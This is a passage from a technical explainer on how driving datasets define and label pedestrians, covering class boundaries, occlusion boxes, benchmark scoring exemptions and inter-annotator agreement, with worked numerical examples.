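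The methods conflict over wheelchair users. *Mixed Signals* (2025), a lidar dataset, restricts "pedestrian" to people traveling on foot, which, read literally, excludes wheelchair users. But German traffic regulations apply the rules for pedestrians to people in manual wheelchairs and require drivers to let wheelchair users cross at pedestrian crossings. If the planner yields only to objects labeled "pedestrian", it will yield to wheelchair users only if that class includes them.

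The requirement to yield groups wheelchair users with people on foot, but another part of the same planner may need them grouped with cyclists. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* puts them under "rider" in its worked example so that the software can predict their speed. Deciding by purpose therefore gives a single answer only once someone specifies the purpose.

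Attributes let a dataset record details about a person without adding a new class. *CAR* (2021), which adds attributes to the objects in Cityscapes, can label someone as a pedestrian and record separately that they are using a vehicle. Other fields record whether someone is pushing something, or is a construction worker or a police officer. The planner can then yield to all pedestrians and use the vehicle field to predict their speed. However, annotators have to answer more questions per person, and each question has its own borderline cases. One field asks whether a pedestrian is hearing-impaired, and the instructions count anyone wearing headphones, which is wrong by the ordinary meaning of the word but sensible for predicting whether someone will hear a car coming.

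Mannequins are the reverse of the wheelchair case, since nobody would call one a pedestrian, but nuScenes labels them as adults. This avoids teaching the network to tell mannequins from people. A network that learns to reject mannequins may also reject a person who is standing very still, and a car should brake for a mannequin lying in the road anyway. The drawback is that the network also treats mannequins in a shop window as people beside the road, so a cautious planner may slow down for them.

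### Merging datasets that draw the line differently

Engineers often combine datasets to get more training images. Suppose they merge 300 images of e-scooter riders labeled "pedestrian" with 100 similar images in which such riders count as background. For a network that outputs the probability p of "pedestrian", the usual loss, averaged over these images, is

L(p) = −0.75 log p − 0.25 log(1 − p),

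which is lowest at p = 0.75. The network learns to be 75% confident about every e-scooter rider, although each annotator was completely certain. If it can tell the datasets apart by camera or city, it may learn both rules and apply whichever fits the look of the street.

The best-known early attempt to repair such conflicts is *MSeg* (2020), by Lambert, Liu and colleagues. They combined several segmentation datasets, in which annotators assign a class to every pixel. A simple merge performed poorly because the classes and annotation practices conflicted, so they wrote a common list of classes and had people relabel more than 220,000 object outlines in over 80,000 images. A network trained on the result ranked first on WildDash, a benchmark of difficult driving scenes, without training on any WildDash images.

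So much relabeling was necessary because a program that has only class names can merge classes but cannot split them. py123d's *Waymo Open Dataset* page describes a current tool that converts driving datasets to a shared set of labels. The tool starts with five types for Waymo's boxes: unknown, vehicle, pedestrian, sign and cyclist. It can turn "cyclist" into a broader class such as "road user", but it cannot find the e-scooter riders among the pedestrians, because nothing in the five types distinguishes them.

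In *Multi-domain semantic segmentation with overlapping labels* (2022), Bevandić, Oršić and colleagues avoid relabeling by changing the loss. They let a dataset's class stand for a set of finer classes. Applied to Waymo, "pedestrian" would mean "walker or e-scooter rider", and the loss for an object with that label would be

−log(p_walker + p_scooter).

If the network gives an e-scooter rider probabilities of 0.2 for walker, 0.7 for scooter and 0.1 for cyclist, the new loss is −log(0.2 + 0.7), or about 0.11, because Waymo's "pedestrian" label covers both walkers and e-scooter riders. Equating "pedestrian" with "walker" would give −log 0.2, or about 1.61, and push the network away from the right answer. The new loss removes this contradiction, and the network can then learn the distinction from a dataset with a separate e-scooter class. Someone must still know that Waymo's label includes e-scooter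 riders, which isn't clear from the class name.

### Deriving classes from traffic law

Merging starts from the existing classes. In *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, Mori, Brown and Peters (2023) instead ask which classes a car needs, beginning with the German traffic regulations.

One way to define categories is to list everything the regulations require of the car and assign each requirement to the objects it concerns. For example, the rule that vehicles must let pedestrians cross at a crossing gives "pedestrian" the requirement "let them cross" and gives "carriageway" only the requirement that the car perceive it. Objects with identical sets of requirements form one category, however different they look, so a tree and a wall can belong together.

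The categories form a tree, with "no requirements" at the root. A category with requirements {A, B, C} goes below one with {A, B}, and if several parents are possible, the official catalogue of penalties determines which one is used. Mistaking an object for its parent category means overlooking the object's extra requirements. If A is "avoid a collision" and B is "let it cross", a car that mistakes an {A, B} object for an {A} object will avoid hitting it but may not yield.

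Mori and colleagues refine the tree in two further steps. They first separate objects by how severe a collision would be and how erratically the objects move, which sets animals and children apart. They then add classes that people can recognize and label, taken from the legal text and existing datasets.

The results section lists 39 legal categories, six more for safety and 80 for perception, while the discussion gives 49 legal and safety categories and 100 for perception. Either total exceeds the 23 classes in nuScenes and the 66 in Mapillary Vistas, a segmentation dataset. The paper concludes that current datasets do not sufficiently account for law and safety. The numbers alone are weak evidence for this, since about half of the legal categories are things like locations, which an object detector would not draw a box around. A better argument is that most confusions between legal categories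 lead directly to breaking a traffic rule. Mori and colleagues looked for categories that a car could safely assume when in doubt, and accepted only two.

Their method justifies distinctions that guideline writers otherwise make from habit or because enough examples happened to be available. It would also expose a conflict between Cityscapes, which groups wheelchair users with riders, and German law, which gives them the rights of pedestrians at a crossing. But they tried it on only one country's regulations and did not test whether a car drives better with the resulting classes. Placing objects by collision risk still required expert judgment.

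The method also leaves out attributes that change over time, so it doesn't help an annotator label the frame in which the cyclist's leg is above the saddle. Traffic law distinguishes people riding bicycles from people pushing them, and the car must behave differently toward each. The regulations don't define when a person getting off a bicycle stops being a rider, so the annotator still has to choose.

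## Occluded, cut-off and very small objects

If an annotator can see only the head and chest of a man standing behind a parked car, he is clearly a pedestrian, but the guideline has to settle whether he gets a label and where his box ends. Such cases are common. *Pedestrian Detection*, by Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, describes the Caltech dataset, for which annotators labeled about 2,300 people in video from a car driving around Los Angeles. More than 70% of these people were at least partly hidden in one or more frames. Researchers call an object occluded when something in front hides part of it, and truncated when the edge of the image cuts it off. Distance causes similar trouble, because a person far down the road may be only 20 pixels tall.

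### Boxing the visible part or the whole object

A visible-part box encloses only what the annotator can see. A full-extent box also takes in the estimated position of whatever is hidden. (Research papers call them modal and amodal boxes.)

*The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge* (Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues) describes a yearly object-recognition competition that began in 2005 and used boxes drawn around only the visible part of each object. Annotators marked an object as "truncated" if its box did not cover its full extent, for example because the object ran past the image edge or was partly behind a wall. Researchers could not use this flag alone to automatically select unobstructed examples for training, so in 2008 the organizers added a flag for heavy occlusion.

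Purdue University's CAM2 project copied most of its annotation guideline from VOC's. Annotators skip an object if less than 10–20% of it is visible, or if it is very small, "at your discretion". They may leave a few stray pixels outside the box, such as a car aerial, if including them would make the box far too large. They mark the object as truncated if more than 15–20% of it is hidden and lies outside the box. Two annotators can follow these instructions and still disagree about whether to label a woman who is 15% visible. To apply the percentages, they also have to estimate the extent of her hidden part, even though they never draw it.

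Caltech's annotators drew two boxes around every partly hidden person, one for the visible part and one for the estimated full body. CityPersons also has both. Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017) could have generated all the boxes in *CityPersons* automatically, because Cityscapes already contained an outline of each person's visible part. They decided against it because boxes around outlines vary in width with a person's stride and shift when something hides the legs, and detectors learn better from aligned examples. The boxes would also have been incompatible with those in Caltech and KITTI, a 2012 driving dataset. The braking example in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* also calls for full-body boxes, but there the reason is that the planning software needs the position of the feet.

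The table compares seven datasets. The last column lists objects that the usual scoring rule leaves out.

| Dataset | Box around a partly hidden person | Record of visibility | Left out of scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | visible part | "truncated"; "occluded" from 2008 | objects marked "difficult" |
| Caltech | both | hidden share, calculated from the boxes | under 20 pixels tall, cut off by the image edge, crowds, doubtful figures |
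| CityPersons | both | hidden share, calculated from the boxes | under 50 pixels tall, more than 35% hidden, seated people, posters and reflections |
| KITTI | full extent | four occlusion codes, share cut off by the image edge | under 25 or 40 pixels tall, depending on the level; "don't care" areas |
| COCO | visible part | none for boxes | crowd regions |
| nuScenes | full extent, in three dimensions | four bands | no lidar or radar points; pedestrians more than 40 meters away |
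| Waymo | visible part in camera images, full extent in lidar data | difficulty level for lidar labels | no laser points; zones without labels |

One person can have both kinds of box in the Waymo dataset. Waymo's *Perception* page says that annotators label the camera images and the lidar data independently, and that the camera boxes cover only visible parts. If an engineer projects the lidar box of a half-hidden pedestrian onto the image, it will therefore be taller than the camera box, although neither is a mistake.

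### A pedestrian 20 meters away

The choice of box matters most when other software calculates something from it. Suppose a camera 1.5 meters above a flat road looks straight ahead, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. An object's height in the image is the focal length times its real height, divided by its distance. For a pedestrian 1.8 meters tall and 20 meters away, this gives

height in the image = 1,000 × 1.8 / 20 = 90 pixels

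feet below the horizon = 1,000 × 1.5 / 20 = 75 pixels

so the top of his head is 15 pixels above the horizon. The focal length is about that of Caltech's camera.

A parked car now hides the lower 40% of him. His visible-part box is 54 pixels tall and his full-extent box is 90. If the boxes are equally wide, the smaller one lies inside the larger, and their IoU is 54 / 90 = 0.6. If a detector were trained on one kind of box and tested on the other, its detection of him would count as correct under a scoring rule that requires an IoU of 0.5, but as a miss under one that requires 0.7.

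More generally, if the lowest share *s* of a person is hidden, the IoU of the two boxes is 1 − *s*. At a threshold of 0.5, the mismatch alone causes a miss only once half the person is hidden. Everingham and colleagues set the threshold low, at 0.5, to allow for inaccurate ground-truth boxes. Dollár and colleagues found that lowering it further hardly changed the scores of the 16 detectors they tested. KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* uses 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists but 0.7 for cars, so the mismatch alone would cause a miss once 30% of a car is hidden.

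A low threshold keeps the difference out of the score, but the car still has to act on the box. A simple way to estimate distance from one camera is to assume that the lower edge of the box touches the road:

distance = 1,000 × 1.5 / (pixels from the horizon down to the lower edge)

The full-extent box ends 75 pixels below the horizon, which gives the correct distance of 20 meters. The visible-part box is 54 pixels tall and starts 15 pixels above the horizon, so it ends 39 pixels below it, which gives about 38 meters. At 50 km/h the car covers 20 meters in 1.4 seconds, but the software would calculate 2.8 seconds from the visible-part box. Estimating the distance from the height of that box doesn't solve the problem, because the software would place a 1.8-meter-tall person who appears 54 pixels tall about 33 meters away.

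These errors nearly always go in the same direction. Dollár and colleagues averaged about 54,000 partly hidden views of pedestrians and found that the feet were hidden most often and the head least often. They attribute this to most obstacles standing on the ground. Software that treats the lower edge of a visible-part box as the feet will therefore tend to place people too far away, and averaging over many frames won't correct the error.

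Visible-part boxes are still a sensible choice if lidar measures the distance, or if another program only needs the pixels that show a person. Reviewers can also check them against the image, which they can't do with full-extent boxes because annotators have to guess where the unseen part is.

### Guessing where the feet are

CityPersons limits the annotator's guesswork to two points. The annotator draws a line from the top of the head to the midpoint between the feet, estimating the position of the head or feet if they are hidden. The software then adds a box around this line, with a width of 0.41 times its height. The visible-part box comes from the Cityscapes outline, so it needs no further drawing.

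The average ratio of width to height in Caltech is 0.41. Dollár and colleagues proposed it as a standard after noticing that a walking person's box widens and narrows with every step while its height changes smoothly. A box with this fixed ratio covers a person's full height but may not cover their full width. For a person 1.8 meters tall, it is about 74 centimeters wide, so a man hailing a taxi will have his hand outside it. This doesn't affect whether a detector found him, but it could matter for software that plans how closely to pass him.

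In the example above, the correct box would be 90 pixels tall and 37 wide. If the annotator guesses the hidden feet 10 pixels too low, the line is 100 pixels long and the box is 41 pixels wide, with an IoU of about 0.81 with the correct box. The estimated distance falls from 20 meters to 17.6. This noticeable error adds to the usual scatter in how annotators draw boxes, but it is much smaller than the 18 meters that the visible-part box would add. The error here is also cautious because it makes the person seem closer, though a guess 10 pixels too high would put the person at 23 meters.

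Video makes the guess easier. In the Caltech dataset, annotators marked a person in a few frames and the labeling tool calculated the boxes in between. The full-extent box hardly changes size while someone walks behind a van, so an annotator can take the height from a frame that shows the whole person, though no such frame existed for 19% of the people. As with the dismounting cyclist, a detector that works on single images has to predict the full-extent box from a head and shoulders alone, while the annotator could use the frames before and after.

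Zhang and colleagues found no uniform way to align seated people or those in unusual postures, so CityPersons gives them only a box around the visible part and leaves them out of its pedestrian score. Three-dimensional estimates sometimes rely on general knowledge alone. For distant vehicles in nuScenes that no laser pulse reached, annotators took the distance from the radar, and the sideways position and width from the camera. Fong and colleagues report that the annotators often couldn't observe the length. They estimated it from what they knew about typical sizes for that type of vehicle, so the "ground truth" for a distant truck can contain the length of an average truck.

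### Recording how much is visible

With two boxes, software can calculate how much of a person is hidden:

hidden share = 1 − area(visible-part box) / area(full-extent box)

For the pedestrian behind the parked car, this gives 0.4. Dollár and colleagues call 1–35% occlusion partial and 35–80% heavy. They treat occlusion above 80% as generally meaning the person is fully hidden.

The calculation is accurate only if the boxes reflect how much of a person is hidden. If a lamp post hides a strip down the middle of a woman's body, her visible-part box is as large as her full-extent box and the formula gives zero. The same happens when an obstacle cuts across someone diagonally. The formula is also easy to get backward. The CityPersons paper defines the occlusion ratio as the visible area divided by the full area, which is actually the visible share. Applying the paper's limit of 0.35 to that number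 would keep only the people who are at least 65% hidden. *Beta R-CNN* (2022) avoids the confusion by stating the limits for the same dataset as visible shares, with 0.65 to 1 for the standard subset.

Other datasets ask annotators to judge visibility directly. TensorFlow's description of KITTI lists four codes: fully visible, partly occluded, largely occluded and unknown. nuScenes records the share of each object that is visible across all six cameras, in bands of 0–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% and 80–100%. The lowest band covers both a man with only a shoe visible and a man visible from the chest up.

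Datasets define "heavy" occlusion differently. *Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification using Keypoint Detection and 2D Body Surface Area* (Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues, 2021) compares the categories of several datasets. In its table, a pedestrian who is 38% hidden has heavy occlusion in Caltech and CityPersons, partial occlusion in Tsinghua-Daimler, and low occlusion in EuroCity Persons. A detector could therefore appear to have become better at finding heavily occluded people only because its developers changed datasets. Definitions differ even for CityPersons alone, where this table limits the heavy category to people who are at most 75% hidden, while *Beta R-CNN* includes people with no visible part.

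Gilroy and colleagues propose replacing annotators' judgment of occlusion with a calculation. A network locates 17 points on the body, such as shoulders, knees and ankles, and estimates whether each is visible. The method then adds up the body parts between visible points, using percentages adapted from a rule doctors use to estimate the area of burns. Each half of a leg counts for 9%. The car hides everything below 72 centimeters on the man behind it, which would usually include both knees and ankles. The method would then count all four halves of his legs as hidden, making him 36% hidden, compared with 40% from the boxes.

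The researchers tested the method on 200 images by pasting obstacles over people whose full outline they had already measured, and it came closer to the true hidden area than the CityPersons formula did. It also gives the same answer every time, which is an advantage over human estimates. But it still depends on human judgment, because the network learned to find knees and ankles from labels made by COCO's annotators, and the researchers set the score above which a point counts as visible.

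### Crowds and people who are out of sight

In a dense crowd, an annotator may be unable to tell where one person ends and the next begins. Caltech's annotators drew one box around such a group and labeled it "People". COCO's annotators individually outlined up to about 10 or 15 objects of a class per image and covered the rest with a crowd region.

Datasets made for crowds require more annotation work. *CrowdHuman* (2018), whose images show about 23 people on average, has three boxes for each person: the full body, the visible part and the head. *WiderPerson* (2019) uses the head-to-foot line for ordinary pedestrians and riders, but puts "partially-visible persons" in a separate class with boxes of any shape, so annotators don't have to guess where hidden feet are. However, a pedestrian who walks behind a car then changes class, which is awkward for software that tracks him over time.

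A person can also be completely hidden. Caltech annotators boxed people only in frames where they were visible. nuScenes annotators followed each object continuously through a scene, but the team later discarded boxes without lidar or radar points. If a boy runs behind a van and reappears two seconds later, he may have no labels for the time in between, though an attentive driver would expect him to come out. Omitting those labels is reasonable for a detector that receives one image, since the image contains no evidence of the boy. A system that remembers earlier frames could do better, but it won't learn to do so from a dataset without those labels, or score higher on that dataset if it does.

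### Scoring rules as part of the specification

The scoring rule determines which of the labels made under the guideline count toward a detector's score. If the rule leaves out everyone under 50 pixels tall, a detector can miss all of them and still get a perfect score, even if annotators labeled them. Anyone who treats the dataset as a specification therefore has to read the guideline and the scoring rule together.

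The main tool is the ignore region, where neither misses nor detections count. Dollár and colleagues keep unwanted labels but mark them to be ignored. They point out that deleting the label for a person would make any detection of that person count as a false alarm.

Matching a detection to an ignore region follows a different formula from IoU, because one region may cover many people:

overlap = area(detection ∩ region) / area(detection)

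Suppose a region 400 pixels wide and 100 tall covers a group at a bus stop, and the detector finds one person in it, with a box of 37 by 90 pixels. The IoU of the box and the region is 0.08, but the box lies entirely inside the region, so the overlap is 1 and the detection matches. Any number of detections can match the same region, so a detector could report 40 people at a bus stop where four are waiting without being penalized.

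Engineers have to make the same exception during training. Zhang and colleagues adapted a standard detector that had been treating ignore regions as background, so it was being trained on images of people labeled as background. Excluding these regions from the training examples reduced its miss rate on Caltech by 1.3 percentage points. KITTI had already added similar "don't care" labels in July 2012 for parts of the images that contain unlabeled objects.

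KITTI sorts the remaining labels into three difficulty levels. At the easy level, an object must be at least 40 pixels tall and unoccluded, with no more than 15% of it cut off by the image edge. The moderate level lowers the minimum height to 25 pixels and allows objects to be partly occluded and up to 30% cut off, and the hard level adds objects that are difficult to see. Separate results for each level could give a fuller picture than a single score, but Fong and colleagues write that most papers compare only the results for cars at the moderate level and so ignore much of the dataset. nuScenes publishes one overall score for this reason. COCO counts objects of every size in its main score and also reports results for those under 32 × 32 pixels separately.

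Size limits need a rule for borderline detections too. Suppose a labeled pedestrian is 52 pixels tall, the limit is 50, and the detector's box measures 48. If the scoring program first removes detections below 50 pixels, the pedestrian counts as missed even though the detector found her. Dollár and colleagues had used this rule in their earlier benchmark and concluded that it made detectors look worse than they were. The rule could also be exploited, because a detector set to return only boxes above 50 pixels gained an advantage over its rivals without finding anyone new. Their revised rule keeps detections down to 50 / 1.25 = 40 pixels.

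### Caltech's "reasonable" subset

Researchers have most often compared pedestrian detectors on Caltech's "reasonable" subset, which contains pedestrians who are at least 50 pixels tall and no more than 35% hidden. CityPersons adopted the same limits. These limits exclude the pedestrian 20 meters away in the example, who is 40% hidden.

The subset excludes more than the extreme cases its name suggests. In Caltech, the median box height is 48 pixels, so the height limit alone excludes more than half of the boxes. Of the boxes around occluded people, only 10% show partial occlusion, while 35% show heavy occlusion and 44% show full occlusion. In CityPersons, which has more crowded streets, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the subset covers roughly 56% of pedestrians. When they introduced that dataset, they applied the exclusion to training as well as testing, so their detectors had no labeled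 examples of heavily occluded people to learn from.

A small calculation shows what this does to a score. Suppose a test set contains 100 labeled pedestrians, and the detector finds the following numbers:

| Group | Labeled | Found | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly visible | 60 | 54 | 10% |
| Heavily occluded | 25 | 10 | 60% |
| Tiny | 15 | 3 | 80% |
| All | 100 | 67 | 33% |

The miss rate is 10% if the scoring rule ignores the 40 difficult cases and 33% if it counts everyone with a label. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only a published miss rate of 10% can't tell which rule was used.

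The exemption also influences which detector ranks first. Suppose a change lets the network detect ten more of the heavily occluded people but makes it miss one more of the clear ones. The overall miss rate falls from 33% to 24%, but the rate on the clear subset, which determines the ranking, rises from 10% to 11.7%. A team trying to rank first would discard the change.

### Minimum laser-point counts

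Lidar benchmarks often define difficulty by the number of laser points on an object. nuScenes requires at least one lidar or radar point per object. Waymo's benchmark ignores lidar labels that contain no laser points. Its harder level includes labels with one to five points and any others that annotators mark as hard.

The number of lidar points on an object falls roughly with the square of its distance. A pedestrian with 80 points at 10 meters has about 20 at 20 meters and 5 at 40 meters, which puts her in Waymo's harder level. If a parked car hides half of her, she reaches that level at about 28 meters.

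A minimum point count is easy to check and requires no judgment from annotators, but it makes the requirement depend on the sensor. If a company switches to a cheaper lidar that sends out half as many pulses, some pedestrians fall below the minimum and the detector no longer has to find them. The detector's score may even improve. A requirement about pedestrians should get harder to meet when the sensor gets worse, because the same people are still on the road.

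### Are the exemptions justified?

The best argument for leaving such objects out of the score is that some of them have no reliable label. Dollár and colleagues report that annotators have difficulty identifying pedestrians below 30 pixels, which with their camera means pedestrians more than 60 meters away. If the annotator was guessing, a detector that disagrees with her may well be right, and counting the disagreement as an error adds noise to the score. Everingham and colleagues similarly wanted to avoid "contaminating" their results with objects that are almost unrecognizable. They kept those labels in the dataset in case later methods could handle them, and a single organizer assigned the "difficult" flag to keep the standard consistent.

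The benchmarks exempt more cases than this argument covers. Annotators are unsure whether a person is there below 30 pixels, but the "reasonable" subset starts at 50. Dollár and colleagues themselves consider 30 to 80 pixels the most important range for driving. At 55 km/h, a person who appears 80 pixels tall is only 1.5 seconds away, and one who appears 30 pixels tall is 4 seconds away. A cutoff in pixels also excludes children at shorter distances than adults. A 1.8-meter adult drops below 50 pixels at 36 meters, and a 1.2-meter child at 24 meters.

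When a person is heavily occluded, an annotator is often certain that someone is there and unsure only where the feet are. This is a good reason to be lenient about the lower edge of the box, but the detector should still be required to find the person. A scoring rule could accept any detection that covers the visible part of the person, or use head boxes like those in *CrowdHuman*.

The case against exemptions is clearest for a child about to step out between parked cars. Suppose she is 1.2 meters tall and 20 meters ahead, and a car hides the lower 60% of her body. At 60 pixels tall, she is large enough to count toward the score, but she is excluded because too much of her is hidden. A car traveling at 50 km/h that reacts within half a second and brakes at 8 meters per second squared needs 7 + 12 = 19 meters to stop, so it has to detect her almost immediately to stop in time. Once she steps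 into the road, she is fully visible and counts toward the score, but by then the car may be too close to stop.

Caltech's rule for truncated people has a similar effect. The dataset's images are 480 pixels tall, so if the camera is level and 1.5 meters above the road, the lower edge of the image cuts off the feet of anyone closer than about 6 meters. The scoring rule always ignores such people. They are the people a car is most likely to hit when it pulls away from a crossing, although a car at city speeds couldn't stop within 6 meters anyway.

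### Scoring by relevance

One option is to decide which people count by the danger they are in, rather than by how easy they are to label or detect. Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues argue in *From Evaluation to Verification* that missing some distant pedestrians may be acceptable, but the detector must find every one who matters for safety. They describe this kind of safety-based measure as a better specification of the system, and begin with distance.

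In general, such a score gives each labeled person *i* a weight *wᵢ*:

weighted miss rate = (sum of *wᵢ* over the people missed) / (sum of *wᵢ* over all labeled people)

The simplest version sets the weight to 1 within a certain distance and 0 beyond it. Suppose 30 of the 100 pedestrians in the table are within 40 meters. The detector finds 19 of the 20 who are clearly visible and 4 of the 10 who are heavily occluded, so it misses 7 of 30, or 23%. The tiny figures are now excluded because they are far away, and an engineer can compare the 40-meter limit with the stopping distance. With the reaction time and braking assumed above, 40 meters is ample at 50 km/h. At 100 km/h the car needs about 62 meters to stop, so a country road would need a longer limit, but the half-hidden child counts under both limits.

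Lyssenko and colleagues tested the idea in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that provides the exact distance of every pedestrian. They trained a network to mark pedestrian pixels on 3,450 simulated images and tested it on 1,196 pedestrians in 486 other images. The IoU between the marked pixels and the correct ones fell roughly linearly with distance, so an average over all distances understates the network's performance on nearby pedestrians and overstates it on distant ones. They also found a threshold for counting someone as detected at which the network found every pedestrian within a given distance. They chose that threshold after seeing the results on the same test images, so this evidence is weaker than it sounds. All the images showed one simulated town in daylight.

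The experiment also needed a visibility rule, even though the simulator's data covered the whole scene, because that data included people hidden behind walls. The researchers kept a pedestrian if the area of the image where the simulator placed her contained any pedestrian pixels, although those pixels might belong to somebody standing in front of her.

Distance is a crude measure of danger, because a man 15 meters ahead who is walking away from the road may matter less than a cyclist 40 meters ahead who is about to cross it. A fuller measure would include speed and direction, which Lyssenko and colleagues leave for later work. Outside a simulator, even the distance has to come from a sensor such as lidar, which may not reach the people who are hardest to see.

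Another approach is to weight detection errors by their effect on the planning software's output. Since 2020, the nuScenes benchmark has also reported planning KL-divergence, which compares what a planner would do given the detector's boxes with what it would do given the human labels. A value of zero means that the plans are the same, so missing a pedestrian adds no penalty if it doesn't change the plan. The measure takes account of speed, direction and road layout without anyone having to write a formula for danger. However, the result depends on the planner. A planner that ignores people standing between parked cars would produce the same plan whether or not the detector found a child there, so the detector would not be penalized for missing her.

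Time can be a better measure than distance for someone who comes out from behind an obstacle. The nuScenes tracking benchmark, which scores how well software follows objects from frame to frame, reports how long an object has been labeled before the software first detects it, and the longest gap after that. Fong and colleagues argue that losing track of an object for several seconds is worse than many short interruptions. For the child between the parked cars, the delay before the first detection is close to what a safety engineer wants to know, since a car at 50 km/h travels 7 meters every half second. But the benchmark measures that delay from her first label. If the guideline requires annotators to wait until a fifth of her is visible, or if the first laser pulse reaches her only when she steps into the road, the measured delay can be zero even though a driver would have noticed her earlier.

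## What disagreement between annotators reveals

Two annotators who follow the same guideline will sometimes label the same figure differently. One boxes a woman who is 15% visible and the other skips her, or one calls a man pushing a bicycle a pedestrian and the other calls him a cyclist. Engineers can't detect these differences if only one person labels each image. If several people label the same images independently, engineers can measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how closely the labels match, and look for the reasons when they don't.

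### Correcting agreement for chance

Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, classify the same 200 figures as "pedestrian" or "other":

| | Ben: pedestrian | Ben: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: pedestrian | 120 | 20 | 140 |
| Ana: other | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

They agree on 170 of the 200 figures, or 0.85. Some of this agreement would occur even if they never looked at the pictures. Ana answers "pedestrian" 70% of the time and Ben 65%, so random answers at those rates would coincide on "pedestrian" in 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455 of cases and on "other" in 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, which makes 0.56 in total. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, expresses how much of the remaining room for agreement the annotators used:

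κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.66

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

The correction matters most when one class is common. If Ana and Ben each call 190 of the 200 figures pedestrians and pick a different ten as "other", they agree on 90% of the figures, but kappa is about −0.05 because they never agree on an "other". The same problem arises in *BhopalMLS* (2026), a lidar dataset of Indian streets with 62 classes of static objects. Its annotators revised their work until they disagreed on fewer than 0.5% of the points along each route, but according to the paper, the largest classes dominate this percentage. Two annotators could disagree about every point in a rare class and still meet the target.

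Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Ana and Ben disagree on 15% of the figures. Of their 400 labels, 270 are "pedestrian", and two labels drawn at random from the 400 would differ with a probability of about 0.44. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.15/0.44, or about 0.66, nearly the same as kappa. Alpha is more flexible than kappa because it works with any number of annotators, allows for missing labels, and can count some disagreements as smaller than others, so that confusing a pedestrian with a cyclist matters less than confusing one with a traffic cone.

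Conventions differ on whether Ana and Ben's score of 0.66 is good. *Assessing Data Quality of Annotations with Krippendorff Alpha* (2019) gives 0.67 as the usual benchmark for good agreement and 0.8 for very good, so their score falls just short of good. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2026), in *KαLOS finds Consensus*, call any score of 0.6 or higher substantial. Neither convention is based on an analysis of what a braking system can tolerate.

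### Matching boxes before comparing labels

Ana and Ben received a list of figures to classify, but annotators who label images for a detector must also find the objects themselves. Comparing two annotators' classes therefore first requires a rule for deciding which of their boxes belong to the same object.

Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst propose a method that first calculates 1 − IoU for every pair of boxes that different annotators drew in an image. It discards pairs that are too far apart and matches the rest, preferring boxes with the same class where several overlap. This produces a table with one row per annotator and one column per object. If an annotator worked on the image but drew no box for an object, the cell is marked "no object". If she never received the image, the cell stays empty and doesn't count. The method then calculates alpha from the table as for any other set of labels.

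The "no object" entries can change the result considerably. Suppose Ana and Ben each also box 10 pedestrians that the other misses. With "no object" as a third answer, they agree on 170 of 220 figures, and kappa falls from 0.66 to 0.52. A pedestrian both miss has no column in the table, so missing him doesn't lower the score.

Agreement also depends on how much two boxes must overlap to count as a match. In *RipBench* (2026), two experts each relabeled 200 images that the other had labeled, marking rip currents, which have blurred edges. They agreed on 98.3% of the boxes when a match required an IoU of 0.5, and on 67.8% when it required 0.75. Pedestrians have sharper edges than rip currents, but readers need to know the threshold to interpret an agreement figure for boxes around either.

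Researchers dispute how to choose the limit. Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022), in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, examined seven kinds of labels, including boxes, and found that alpha becomes hard to interpret when someone has to choose a formula for the distance between two labels. They propose replacing it with other measures. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst consider that an over-correction, so they keep alpha and derive the limit from the data. They compare boxes that different people drew in the same image with boxes from different images, which can match only by chance, and set the limit where the two cases are equally likely. This removes an arbitrary choice, but a dataset with loosely drawn boxes may then get a more lenient limit, which makes its alpha harder to compare with another dataset's.

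### Four causes and how to tell them apart

An engineer who looks at the 30 figures on which Ana and Ben disagree finds that 22 of them are people pushing bicycles. Ana called 16 of these people pedestrians and Ben called the other 6 pedestrians, because the guideline doesn't mention the case. The engineer adds a rule that anyone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian. If both annotators follow it, they agree on 142 pedestrians and 50 others, with 4 disagreements in each direction:

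κ = (0.96 − 0.606) / (1 − 0.606) ≈ 0.90

One added sentence resolved most of the disagreement, but it won't help with the remaining eight figures if the cause there is different. Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, list several reasons why people label differently. The concept may allow more than one interpretation, the scene or the sensor may provide too little information, or someone may simply make a mistake. It is useful to divide the problem of interpretation further, since some gaps in a guideline are mere oversights and others conceal a real dispute about what the concept should cover. That gives four causes, each with its own test:

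| Cause | Example | Test | What confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Ben clicks the wrong class for a clearly visible man | Ben labels the image again two weeks later | he changes his answer |
| Silent or unclear rule | a person pushing a bicycle | rewrite the rule and try it on new annotators | they agree on such cases |
| Too little evidence | a dark shape at dusk | show more frames, or data from another sensor | the annotators reach the same answer |
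| Contested concept | a woman on a café chair at the curb | ask whoever is responsible for the concept | people with different purposes give different answers |

When an annotator relabels a picture and changes her answer, she may have been guessing rather than correcting a slip. If the picture gives her no clue, her answer will change about half the time. A changed label is therefore good evidence of a slip only when the picture is clear. An unchanged label doesn't show that the first one was right, because an annotator who has misunderstood the guideline will misunderstand it again.

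A new rule should be tested on people who haven't taken part in the discussion, because Ana and Ben might agree after an hour of talking about bicycles whatever the rule says. The rule may also create a new problem. Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Annotations*, describe a widely used rule that a cyclist waiting at a traffic light is a pedestrian if at least one foot is on the ground. This settles the definition, but in some of their images nobody can see whether the foot touches the ground. The rule has therefore replaced disagreement about the definition with disagreement about what the image shows, which more wording won't remove.

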